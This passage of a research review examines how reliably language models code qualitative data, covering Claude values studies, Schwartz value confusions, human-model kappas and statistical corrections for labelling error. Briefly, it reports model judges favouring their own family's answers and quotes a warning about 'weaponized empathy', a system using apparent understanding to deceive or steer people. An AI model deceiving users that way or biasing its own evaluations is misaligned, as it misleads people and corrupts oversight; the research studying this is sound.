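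These percentages are a poor measure of how good the coding was. The published base rates average about 8% per code, so a coder that always answered no would match people on about 92% of decisions, more than any of the models did. The discussions also contained little reasoning. OpenHermes gave a reason for its code in only about 80 of 900 sampled turns. The experiment is good evidence against adding discussion between small models by default, but it leaves open whether stronger models that argue from the text would benefit.

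Two copies of the same model can agree with each other and still be wrong. Kim and Mitchell had two copies of GPT-4o-mini argue for up to three rounds, write a new coding rule whenever they settled a dispute, and then recode everything. Kappa between the copies was above 0.85 for all 20 codes, but their F1 against human labels averaged only 0.68. Kim and Mitchell had removed cases to balance the data, and if that left equal numbers of yes and no cases, a coder that always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.67.

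Accuracy after discussion was higher where the copies had argued for longer and settled fewer of their disputes. Kim and Mitchell think borderline cases bring out details that clarify a code's scope. The finding is a correlation, so the codes that prompted long arguments may have differed in other ways too. Checking labels may work better than open discussion. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ahtisham and colleagues in which kappa rose by 58% when models verified their own or each other's labels.

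### Is codebook coding more reliable than open coding?

Marston and colleagues write that the clearest pattern in the published research is that models do better at codebook coding than at open coding. Li and colleagues write nearly the opposite, that models have produced promising results in open coding but often struggle to follow a theory-based codebook. Few of the studies behind either claim had the same model do both tasks on the same text.

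DeRegnaucourt and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a transcript of four medical students discussing an AI tool for practising clinical cases. Three people first openly coded the transcript and agreed on a codebook of 49 codes. GPT-4o then coded it twice, once with its own codes and once with their codebook. With the codebook, percent agreement averaged 96% and kappa averaged 0.71. Of the 137 codes that GPT-4o made up itself, only 31% matched a human code.

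The contrast between 96% and 31% is misleading because the 96% comes mostly from codes that neither the model nor the people applied. The published counts allow a fairer comparison.

| Measure | With the codebook | Open coding |
|---|---|---|
| What the model produced | 151 uses of a code | 137 codes |
| Share that matched people's coding | 62% | 31% |
| Share that matched or was a reasonable alternative | Not assessed | 58% |
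| Share of people's coding that the model found | 77% of 122 uses | 57% of 49 codes |

Codebook coding still scores higher, but by a much smaller margin. Open coding was also judged more leniently, since raters could accept an idea that was missing from the human list, while any departure from people's coding counted as an error with the codebook. Under the more lenient rule, raters might have accepted some of the 57 codes that GPT-4o wrongly applied. The codebook also had an advantage because it came from the same transcript and included quotations from it as examples. A codebook written for other texts would probably fit less well.

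*ChatGPT for Automated Qualitative Research* (Bijker, Merkouris and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to code forum posts about eating less sugar. Kappa between repeated runs of the model was 0.72 to 0.82 with coding schemes it had developed from the posts, and 0.58 to 0.73 with schemes based on a psychological theory. These figures don't measure agreement with people. The result suggests that categories drawn from the data are easier to apply consistently than categories from a theory. It doesn't show whether open coding is more reliable than codebook coding, because the model was applying a fixed list of categories in both cases.

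*Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, a review, describes another early comparison that favoured open coding. For ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard, 71% of open themes overlapped, while consistency in codebook coding was 50% to 58%. Here too, the percentages measure different things, since two analysts can find the same broad themes and still disagree about which passages belong to them.

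The common claim is therefore plausible for clear, well-defined codes, but the direct evidence is weak, and a codebook doesn't guarantee reliable coding. Even when given a definition, GPT-4o had a kappa of only 0.15 on questions that involved reasoning about a disease process. For open coding, the 31% match in DeRegnaucourt and colleagues' study is hard to interpret. Two people doing open coding also produce different lists, so 31% might be poor or fairly normal, and the study has no human figure for comparison. A better test would have several people do both open coding and codebook coding independently on the same new texts, then compare the model's agreement with the human benchmark for each task.

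## Codebook labelling of values and of assistant conversations

Anthropic's July 2026 study, *Claude's values across models and languages*, used a model to mark each of the 339 values in its codebook as present or absent in 309,815 Claude conversations, which makes about 105 million yes-or-no decisions. All the conversations involved subjective tasks. They were split evenly across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations date from two weeks in May 2026, and Sonnet 4.6 did the labelling.

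The model had to consider every value and could answer "absent" when it found nothing, whereas in the 2025 study Claude made up its own labels. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a question asks for every user's attitude to running without offering an "absent" option, and Claude may infer from a request for book recommendations that the user dislikes running.

### From 339 values to four axes

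To compare the models, the team used dimensionality reduction, a statistical technique that replaces many variables with a few by finding which ones vary together. Conversations labelled "warmth" were often also labelled "encouragement", and less often "accuracy". The technique turns this pattern into an axis from warmth to rigour and places every conversation on it. The team controlled for each conversation's task, its topic and the user's values, all of which Claude had also labelled, so that differences between models would not simply reflect what people had asked them.

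| Axis | Strongest values at the first end | Strongest values at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences, engagement | Responsible communication, responsibility, responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth or rigour | Positive framing, warmth, positivity, encouragement | Rigour, accuracy, transparency, efficiency |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, depth and substance, user empowerment, critical thinking | Brevity, respect for preferences, compliance, accommodation |
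| Candour or execution | Intellectual honesty, honesty, intellectual humility, transparency | Results orientation, optimisation, action orientation, order |

Together the four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after these controls. If the 339 labels were unrelated and all varied equally, four axes would capture only about 4/339, or 1.2%, so the labels are clearly correlated. But the other 85% lies outside the axes, and a researcher would learn almost nothing from them about a rare value such as "filial piety".

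Some of the pattern may also come from the codebook. "Warmth", "positivity" and "positive framing" are close in meaning, and a single cheerful sentence could receive all three labels. The three kinds of responsibility at the caution end have the same problem. An axis could then appear even if the model was reacting to only one feature of the reply. Merging the near-synonyms and repeating the analysis would show how much of the 15% remains.

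The two ends of an axis are not always opposites either. The Decoder notes that depth and brevity can occur in the same conversation, as can candour and execution. For example, a reply can explain one point at length and keep the rest short.

The differences between models are small. Opus 4.7 averages 0.24 standard deviations toward caution, and Sonnet 4.6 averages 0.14 toward deference. If the scores follow a bell curve with a similar spread for both models, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time. With more than 100,000 conversations per model, sampling error is only about 0.003 standard deviations, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, though faulty labels could explain it.

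The model also wrote a short description of how Claude expressed each value it marked, and the team grouped these descriptions to see what the scores meant in practice. Opus 4.7 more often warned of risks without being asked and challenged false assumptions, while Sonnet 4.6 more often joked, offered comfort and affirmed the user's ideas. Across languages, Claude leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and toward rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic suggests that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker could therefore show Claude the same business plan and form different opinions of its quality.

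### How Anthropic checked the labels

The Decoder reports two checks, a manual review and a test on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. Anthropic's article gives no kappa, alpha or other agreement statistic for the labels, so readers can't compare their reliability with the alphas of 0.4 to 0.5 that crowdworkers and experts reach with much shorter lists. A manual review is also weaker evidence if the reviewers saw the model's answers first, as the reviewers for Huang and colleagues did.

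The translation test checks whether a conversation's language affects its labels. A translated conversation has the same content as the original, so its labels should stay the same. If the model marks "warmth" in the Hindi version but not in the English one, the difference comes from the labelling or the translation, not from Claude's behaviour toward Hindi speakers. In *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, four models, including Sonnet 4.6, rated a set of sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society, and the ratings still depended on the language of the prompt. That result is a good reason to run the test, but the effect on labels could be much smaller, because rating a topic invites an opinion in a way that labelling a reply does not.

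Anthropic could not fully rule out remaining language effects, according to The Decoder. The test covers fewer than half of the study's 20 languages. Translation can also change what the study measures. Hindi, unlike English, makes a speaker choose between more and less polite words for "you", so a translator who picks the polite form adds a courtesy that a careful coder might rightly mark. Labels can also be consistent across languages and still be wrong.

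Anthropic also notes that its results match how people already see the models, and takes this as a sign that the method is "tracking something real about how the models actually behave". Users have commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and staff found it more transparent and humble. Staff also found Opus 4.6 briefer, and the company described Sonnet 4.6 as warm in its launch post.

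This is some evidence, since random labels would be unlikely to produce a profile that people recognise. It would be better evidence if someone had collected the impressions systematically and written them down before the analysis, because loose impressions are easy to match afterwards. The remark about brevity fits if staff were comparing the two Opus models, but Sonnet 4.6 leaned further toward brevity than Opus 4.6 did (0.14 against 0.08). The launch post also called Sonnet 4.6 honest, but its published profile has no lean toward candour. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's own descriptions of its models are not an independent check.

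Even a perfect match would support only the averages, because a model coder that got "warmth" wrong at random in 30% of conversations would still rank three models correctly with samples this large. Anthropic also cites no impressions of how Claude differs between languages, where biased labelling could distort the results most.

Human coders could test the axes directly without coding all 339 values. The 29 values named in the table above contribute most to the axes. Coders who had not seen the model's answers could mark those 29 in a few hundred conversations per language, with extra conversations for the rarer values. "Transparency" would deserve particular attention because it moves a conversation toward both rigour and candour, so a consistent error in applying that label would shift a model's position on two axes.

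### Which of Schwartz's values models confuse

Schwartz's ten values are a simpler codebook, and Chetvergov and colleagues tested how well 20 models apply it. Each model read the 1,000 Russian texts that pairs of people had coded with a kappa of 0.582, and named the value each text most clearly expressed, followed by two alternatives. For example, a text saying that people have to study and gain knowledge on their own has the reference label self-direction. Across the models, the first choice matched the reference label for 68.3% of texts, and one of the three choices matched it for 89.2%.

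Just over half of the errors (50.9%) confused neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle. The figure would have been 24.4% if each model had chosen its wrong answers at random while using each label as often as it actually did. Many of the confusions ran mainly in one direction.

| Confusion | Share of texts with the first value | Share in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism labelled as benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
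| Stimulation labelled as hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity labelled as security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition labelled as conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

A one-way confusion distorts counts more than a two-way one, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The models recognised universalism in only 47.5% of the texts that expressed it, although they were right 83.3% of the time when they chose it. Chetvergov and colleagues read 62 texts on which at least half the models had made the same mistake. The models had often read concern for everyone's welfare as care for particular people, and they had read following a rule as the safety that the rule provides. If an assistant advised a town to extend its bus service to a poor district because everybody should be able to get to work, a model making the first mistake would record kindness and miss the appeal to equality.

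This tendency also varies by model. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Two teams analysing the same data, one with SOLAR and the other with Granite, could therefore disagree about whether people were seeking pleasure or excitement. Grouping the ten values into Schwartz's four broad orientations doesn't solve the problem. "Openness to change", which here covers self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, made up about 30% of the reference labels but 35% of the models' labels.

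Individual people matched the reference label 78.1% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the average model and 85.9% for the best one, Gemma 4 26B. All ten values are equally common in the set, so chance agreement with the reference is 10%, and these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.76, 0.65 and 0.84. But the reference labels came from the two models whose agreement decided which texts entered the set, so Gemma may have outscored people partly because it labels texts the way other models do.

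The models were at a disadvantage because their instructions gave only the names of the values, while people had a guide with definitions and examples. For 611 texts, two people independently chose the same label as the two construction models, so there is little doubt about the main value. The 20 models matched that label only 70.6% of the time. Definitions might well have helped, since a model given only the word "universalism" has to infer how it differs from benevolence.

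Chetvergov and colleagues cite two related projects. Milkova and Rudnev recommend calibrating Schwartz labels for languages other than English, having experts verify them, and studying the pattern of errors as well as their number. Epstein and colleagues found large differences among people, and among models, in how they rated the values in social media posts.

### A model's reading of people's own values

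Coders usually judge single messages, but a model can also try to infer what the writer values in general. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people texted a chatbot for a month, averaging 159 exchanges each. A model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to a survey with three questions on each of Schwartz's 19 values. The predictions matched the participants' own answers moderately well for values as a whole, but they overestimated how much people cared about self-direction and underestimated how much they cared about tradition.

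In two-hour interviews, the participants examined what the model had inferred, the evidence it gave, and its attempts to answer questions as they would. Thirteen of them came away convinced that AI can understand human values. They liked seeing themselves from the outside and discovering connections between topics, but objected when the model made too much of something they had said, missed a cultural nuance, or relied on a stock character.

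No friend or trained coder read the same chats and filled in the survey, so the moderate match cannot be compared with human performance. The task is also harder than coding expressed values. A person may value a family tradition and never mention it to a chatbot, while almost any talk about jobs, hobbies and plans involves making one's own choices. The chats could therefore have caused both errors. Still, the models in the Russian study also underused the tradition label, giving it to 6.7% of the texts when it applied to 10%. Researchers who use a model to count Schwartz's values have reason to check tradition with particular care.

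The 13 who were convinced had seen the model's reading and its reasons before they judged it, as reviewers do in an acceptance review. Yun and colleagues warn that this persuasiveness could enable "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of a person to deceive or steer them. The survey is the stronger test for measuring values because the predictions can be checked against participants' answers.

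### Value scores in a test of model specifications

In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used a scale to record how strongly a reply favours a value, which a yes-or-no label doesn't show. They were looking for cases in which the principles in model specifications conflict. These specifications are the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

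Researchers took pairs from Anthropic's list of 3,307 values and generated more than 300,000 requests that make it hard to satisfy both. In one, an internet company that serves rich cities and poor rural areas considers charging the rural customers less, which sets "social equity" against "business effectiveness". Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude Opus 4 argued for the lower prices, and GPT-4.1 emphasised profit.

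A model judge then scored each answer on each value from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it), using a written description of the scale. The team measured disagreement between the twelve models as the standard deviation of their scores. If six models scored 5 on social equity and six scored 1, the standard deviation would be 2. At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 requests. On more than 70,000 requests, some models favoured a value that others opposed.

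The judges were mostly Claude models, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the scores. They found that Claude models prioritized "ethical responsibility" more consistently than the others, OpenAI's models favoured "efficiency and resource optimization", and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok more often stressed "emotional depth and authentic connection". A judge from another company might have scored the responses differently. Using a list of values found in Claude's conversations to choose the requests may also have given the values Claude models prioritize more chances to appear.

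Zhang and colleagues did measure agreement between judges, but on a different question: whether answers complied with OpenAI's published specification. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.42. Many of the disagreements came from the wording of the rules. In one case, Gemini judged an answer that pushed back on a user's request to be compliant because the specification compares the model to a conscientious employee. Claude judged it non-compliant because the user had only asked for some text to be transformed.

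The 0.42 doesn't measure the reliability of the value scores. Those scores could be more reliable, because each judge had a description of the value and of every point on the scale, or less reliable, because judges can differ in more ways on a seven-point scale than when choosing between "compliant" and "not compliant". The article doesn't compare the scores with human ones, and Zhang and colleagues suggest human feedback as a next step.

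The scores have indirect support. All five OpenAI models tested broke the specification on the same request 5 to 13 times as often when the request had high disagreement as when it did not. Meaningless scores would not have predicted this. The result supports using the scores to find requests on which models disagree, but it can't show that a particular answer deserved a 5 for social equity, and it relies on model judges at both steps.

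### People and models coding the same transcripts

Two studies published in 2026 report how well people agreed with each other, and with a model, when coding the same features of assistant conversations. The studies of Claude's values lack this comparison. Neither 2026 study coded values, but both used ordinary advice questions and the replies to them, so they show which parts of such conversations a model can code about as well as a person.

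In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) studied 16,447 requests for advice from public chat logs. A model sorted the requests into 25 topics, which the researchers also combined into seven groups. Claude Haiku 4.5 coded the first reply to each request. Two people, one of them an author, coded a sample of 100 without seeing the model's labels.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, looked at what assistants do when a user disputes their answer. A script challenged 14 models in 2,310 scenarios, with objections that ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". This produced 32,340 replies, which Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, coded in four ways:

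- Claim outcome, which is whether the reply maintains, modifies, abandons or replaces the original claim.
- Authority, which is whether the assistant still speaks for itself, refers the user to an outside expert or source, or yields to the user.
- Social strategy, which is whether it validates the user, stays neutral or pushes back.
- Evidence, which is whether it gives only an assertion, reasoning, a general appeal to authority or a named source.

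The model also recorded whether the reply contained an explicit apology. One expert coded 320 of the replies, and a second independently coded 100 of those. The table gives the kappas from both studies.

| Feature | Number of categories | Between two people | Between the model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit apology | 2 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Reply asks a clarifying question | 2 | 0.74 | 0.52 and 0.65 |
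| Topic group of the request | 7 | 0.72 | 0.61 and 0.61 |
| Topic of the request | 25 | 0.70 | 0.55 and 0.57 |
| Social strategy | 3 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Authority | 3 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Claim outcome | 4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Evidence | 4 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Reply covers features a buyer can check in advance, such as price | 2 | 0.35 | 0.34 and 0.45 |
| Reply gives a direct answer | 2 | 0.34 | −0.02 and 0.18 |

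Apologies are by far the easiest feature to label because they come in a few set phrases. People also agree fairly well on topics, but the model falls 0.10 to 0.15 short of the human benchmark there. It did very well on clear topic groups. Its F1 against each person's labels was 0.96 and 1.00 for the relationships and emotions group, but only 0.41 and 0.35 for "other", which is defined only as what the other groups leave out. The model matched one of the coders on 89% of the requests that coder felt confident about and 41% of those the coder felt unsure about.

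For the seven groups, the model gave a different answer on 19 of the 76 requests on which the two people agreed. So Baek and colleagues are only partly right to describe the model's topic labels as within the range of human disagreement, though people also disagreed on many of the cases it got wrong.

By Baek and colleagues' own figures, the model agreed with at least one person as well as the two people agreed with each other on only three of the six reply features they checked, although they report five. Two of the three, the number of options in a reply and how specific its recommendations are, don't appear in the table above because they were measured with rank correlations instead of kappa. For clarifying questions, the model agreed less with each person than the two people agreed with each other. Only about 8% of replies contain such questions, so a sample of 100 includes few of them.

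The coders disagreed about "direct answer" because of how it was defined. For 30 long, vague requests, the first human coder marked 93% of the replies as containing a direct answer, the second marked 43% and the model marked 20%. When the first coder recoded the replies under a stricter reading of the definition, kappa with the model rose from −0.02 to 0.33. The disagreement affects the study's finding that assistants are less likely to answer such requests directly than ordinary ones. The labels from the model and the second coder both showed this drop, but the first coder's original labels did not.

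On claim outcome, the model's kappa was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between people, but Alnasser and colleagues conclude that the categories themselves are hard to tell apart. For example, if an assistant first says that a medicine is safe and then says that it is safe for most people, one coder may label the claim "maintained" and another "modified". Merging "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced" raised both kappas to 0.67, which supports their conclusion.

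Their figures also point to a weakness in the model. The two experts agreed on the claim outcome for 69 of the 100 replies they both coded, but the model matched them on only 44.9% of those. If the categories were equally hard for everyone, the model should have done much better on replies that two people independently coded the same way. With the finer categories merged, it matched 85.2% of the cases on which the experts agreed. The model therefore recognised whether an assistant had kept or dropped its claim, but applied the finer distinction differently from the experts. Similar kappas can hide this because they don't show which cases the coders disagreed on.

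For authority and evidence, the model agreed with the first expert more closely than the second expert did. Agreement between the experts was measured on a third as many replies, so part of the difference may be chance. The first expert may also have followed the written codebook more literally, which would bring those labels closer to the model's, since the model had only the codebook.

### How far these results carry over to values

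Users usually name the topic of a request, as when someone asks which laptop to buy, so a coder can identify it without guessing what else the user could have asked. When an assistant shows a value without stating it, the text has no such marker. People who agree on topics with a kappa of 0.70 can therefore be expected to agree less on values, and a model that scores 0.55 on topics may not score 0.55 on "user empowerment".

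Apologies carry over even less. Alnasser and colleagues found that 58.7% of the replies with an explicit apology kept the original claim. In a typical case, an assistant would apologize for the confusion and then repeat that the capital of the United Kingdom is London. The model coded apologies almost perfectly, but a study that took them as a sign of "intellectual humility" would still be wrong much of the time. The same mistake is possible with any value that has a familiar phrase attached to it. When the assistant told the payroll clerk "Only you can decide", it may have been showing respect for her autonomy, or politely opening a reply that steers her firmly toward caution.

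The authority code is a closer match. A reply counts as transferring authority when it sends the user to a doctor, a lawyer or a named source, and Claude labelled much the same behaviour "deference to expertise" in the conversation about currency trading. The model's kappa of 0.78 suggests it can code values tied to a definite act like this one, but human agreement was only 0.56, which is a reason for some caution.

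Claim outcome resembles the values that come in degrees. Deciding whether a reply modifies a claim or repeats it with a qualification is much like deciding whether an assistant supports a user's values strongly or mildly, the distinction Huang and colleagues' reviewers found hardest. Coding "direct answer", like coding "helpfulness", depends on how strictly coders read the rule.

The studies also differ in the number of labels. Baek and colleagues' coders chose one topic per request, while Anthropic's model could mark any number of 339 values. Many of those values are probably too rare for a sample of 100 or 320 to yield a useful kappa. The closest comparison is Liu and colleagues' study of educators' messages to an AI assistant, which used 72 codes and found that people agreed with each other much more than with models.

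Some of the 29 values at the ends of Anthropic's axes are easier to label than others. A coder can identify "encouragement" from particular words and "brevity" from the length of the reply, but has to judge what the reply is meant to do when labelling "user empowerment", "order" or "engagement". Of the four axes, warmth or rigour probably has the most reliable labels, at least within a single language. It is also the axis on which Claude differs most between languages.

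## What labelling errors do to the results, and how to correct them

A model can agree closely with human coders and still report a value at almost twice its true rate. Suppose "harm prevention" occurs in 500 of 10,000 conversations, or 5%. The model correctly identifies 90% of these conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 95% of the others (its specificity).

| | Value present | Value absent | Total |
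|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Model answers no | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The model labels 94.75% of conversations correctly, and its kappa with the correct labels is 0.61, which is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. But it marks the value as present in 9.25% of conversations, and about half of these positive labels (475 of 925) are false. The value is so rare that a small error rate among conversations without it produces almost as many false positives as there are real cases.

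The distortion depends on how common the value is. With the same error rates, a value that occurs in 50% of conversations would appear to occur in 47.5%, and one that occurs in 0.5% would appear to occur in 5.4%. A value that occurs in 5% of conversations would therefore look less than twice as common as one that occurs in 0.5%, although it is ten times as common.

### Recovering the true rate

A team that knows the model's error rates can work backwards. The model's positive labels consist of the real cases it catches and its false alarms:

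p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Here p is the share the model reports, θ is the true share, q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ is the specificity. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05, the true rate. The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen (1978). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for models that judge other models' answers, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from answers that people have labelled.

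The correction assumes that the human labels are right and that the model does better than chance. It also assumes that the error rates in the human-labelled set hold for the other conversations. In a study that compares groups, these rates have to hold in every group.

The error rates also need to be precise. Suppose people check 100 conversations without the value and find that the model correctly rejected 95 of them. The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from about 0.89 to 0.98. The corrected rate is 8.2% at 0.98 and below zero at 0.89. An error in sensitivity matters much less here, since using 0.80 instead of 0.90 would only raise the corrected rate from 5% to 5.7%.

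### When error rates differ between groups

Comparisons between groups are fairly reliable if the model's error rates are the same in every group. Suppose the model finds 90% of the conversations that express a value and wrongly labels 5% of those that don't. True rates of 5% and 10% would then appear as 9.25% and 13.5%. The gap shrinks from 5 to 4.25 percentage points, but the order is still right.

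Labelling errors can create a false difference between groups when the error rates differ between them. Suppose two assistants both express harm prevention in 5% of conversations, but the first adds routine disclaimers that the model often mislabels as harm prevention. If sensitivity is 0.90 for both assistants, and specificity is 0.95 for the first and 0.98 for the second, the model labels 9.25% of the first assistant's conversations and 6.4% of the second's as harm prevention. With 100,000 conversations per assistant, this false gap is more than 20 times its standard error, so it would pass any significance test. Correcting both figures with a specificity of 0.95 widens the gap, giving 5% and 1.6%. Both figures return to 5% only when each is corrected with that assistant's own error rates. The same problem arises when a study compares languages or topics.

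Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured such differences in error rates by having two larger models judge whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered exam questions correctly. Fiedler summarised each judge's accuracy as J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies any difference in error rates. On biology questions, Mistral Large, one of the judges, had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. A comparison on those questions that used the same error rates for both models confidently placed the weaker model ahead.

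Researchers don't always test the assumption that a classifier's error rates are the same across all the data they correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected for classifier errors when estimating how often pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar. The classifier had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, but the human-labelled set contained no pairs in which people had written both reviews. The paper calls it "plausible but untested" that the same error rates apply to those pairs.

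### Models that label their own family's text

Error rates are especially likely to differ between assistants when a study compares assistants from several developers and the model coder comes from one of those developers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models answer yes or no to whether a reply met a criterion, much as in codebook coding. A program could check some of the criteria, such as whether a reply avoided commas or whether code passed a test.

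They divided how often a model wrongly passed its own failing replies by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On the code tests, this ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. On instructions such as avoiding commas, it was clearly above 1 for only two models. The figure of 20 may not reflect favouritism, since a model that overlooked a bug while writing code could easily overlook it again when judging the code. Whatever the cause, one assistant in a comparison gets too many positive labels.

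For medical conversations, where many criteria were subjective, the ratio was 1.54 for GPT-5, close to 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, which graded itself more harshly than it graded other models. The reference was a majority vote of five models, not human judgement. The bias changed overall scores by up to 10 points, and criteria about communication were among the most affected. In the tests with checkable instructions, a vote among models from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

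Models can also favour replies from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families of 2024 choose the better of two replies, and no model judged its own. Replies got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, so familiarity may explain much of it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own family's medical answers an average of 1.27 places higher than other judges did, but this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer.

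Models don't always favour their own answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average score of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, while Sonnet 5 gave Luna's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. *Play Favorites* (2025) found almost no self-bias in older Claude models but did find it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Huang and colleagues used to label conversations that were mostly its own.

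None of these experiments tested the labelling of values, and a label such as "warmth" is not a grade. But many value labels are flattering, so a model that rates its own family's replies highly might also find "honesty" in them more readily. This is a bigger risk for Zhang and colleagues' comparison of four developers than for Anthropic's comparison of three Claude models, where the coder is related to all three. Some risk remains in Anthropic's comparison because Sonnet 4.6 labelled both its own conversations and those of the two Opus models.

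### Errors that vary with language

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that model judges' scores shift systematically with the language of the text, and that different models shift in the same direction. As the title indicates, languages with less training data tend to get higher scores. The usual accuracy test, in which a judge picks the better of two replies, can't detect this, because raising both scores by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. Agreement with a second model is also a poor check when both models share the bias.

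When models follow a codebook, their agreement with human coders also varies by language. In *Universal NER v2* (2026), three models used written guidelines to mark the names of people, places and organisations in 19 datasets. Their agreement with human coders ranged from strong on a Greek dataset to low on a Czech one, and they systematically marked too many names in some cases and too few in others. Names are much easier to recognise than values. Anthropic's test on translated conversations checks for this kind of error, but measuring its size would require human coding in each language.

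### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

A researcher has to choose a model and write a prompt, and another reasonable choice might lead to a different finding. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science datasets, with at least five prompts per task, and used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared each conclusion with the one from human labels, using the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05.

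| Error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| No significant difference where human labels show one | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o had the lowest overall risk of the 18 models. Even when an analysis of its labels found a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 41% on average.

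On one task, even some labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time. Baumann and colleagues also found no link between the risk of a wrong conclusion and agreement among human coders. Passing Calderon and colleagues' test for replacing a human coder didn't guarantee a correct conclusion either. That test measures how well a model labels individual texts, not whether its errors are spread evenly across the groups being compared.

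A dishonest researcher could exploit these differences. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, the rates for false and hidden differences were still 69.7% and 68.1%. Prompt style, such as whether the prompt included examples, accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of error. No style was reliably safe, although rewording a prompt could change an individual result.

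These percentages are a poor guide to the error rate of a study done today, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and a limit of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer left them no room to reason. With a fixed significance threshold, a tiny change in p can also change the conclusion, and about 70% of borderline results with no real difference behind them came out as significant. On the other hand, the team had removed texts on which human coders disagreed, so the material was cleaner than most conversations about values. Better models make fewer errors, but much smaller biases can come out as significant in a study of 300,000 conversations than in these samples of at most 10,000 texts.

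### Correcting with a random sample of human labels

A random sample of human labels can correct the results without any assumption about where the model goes wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a simple way to do this. To estimate how common a value is, a team would:

1. Have the model label every conversation.
2. Have people code a random sample blind.
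3. Calculate how far the model's rate in the sample exceeds the human rate.
4. Subtract this excess from the model's rate in the other conversations.

Suppose people code 500 of the 10,000 conversations and find harm prevention in 25 (5.0%), while the model marks it in 46 of the same 500 (9.2%). The model overcounts by 4.2 percentage points. If it marks harm prevention in 9.25% of the other 9,500 conversations, subtracting 4.2 points gives a corrected estimate of 5.05%.

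Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed for social scientists, is more flexible. The researcher again has the model label everything and has experts code a random sample, but may sample some kinds of text more heavily as long as each text's chance of selection is known and above zero. A statistical model then learns to predict the expert's label from the language model's label and other features of the text. To avoid testing predictions on the data that produced them, the researcher splits the texts into groups and predicts each group's labels from the others. Finally, each text gets a corrected score:

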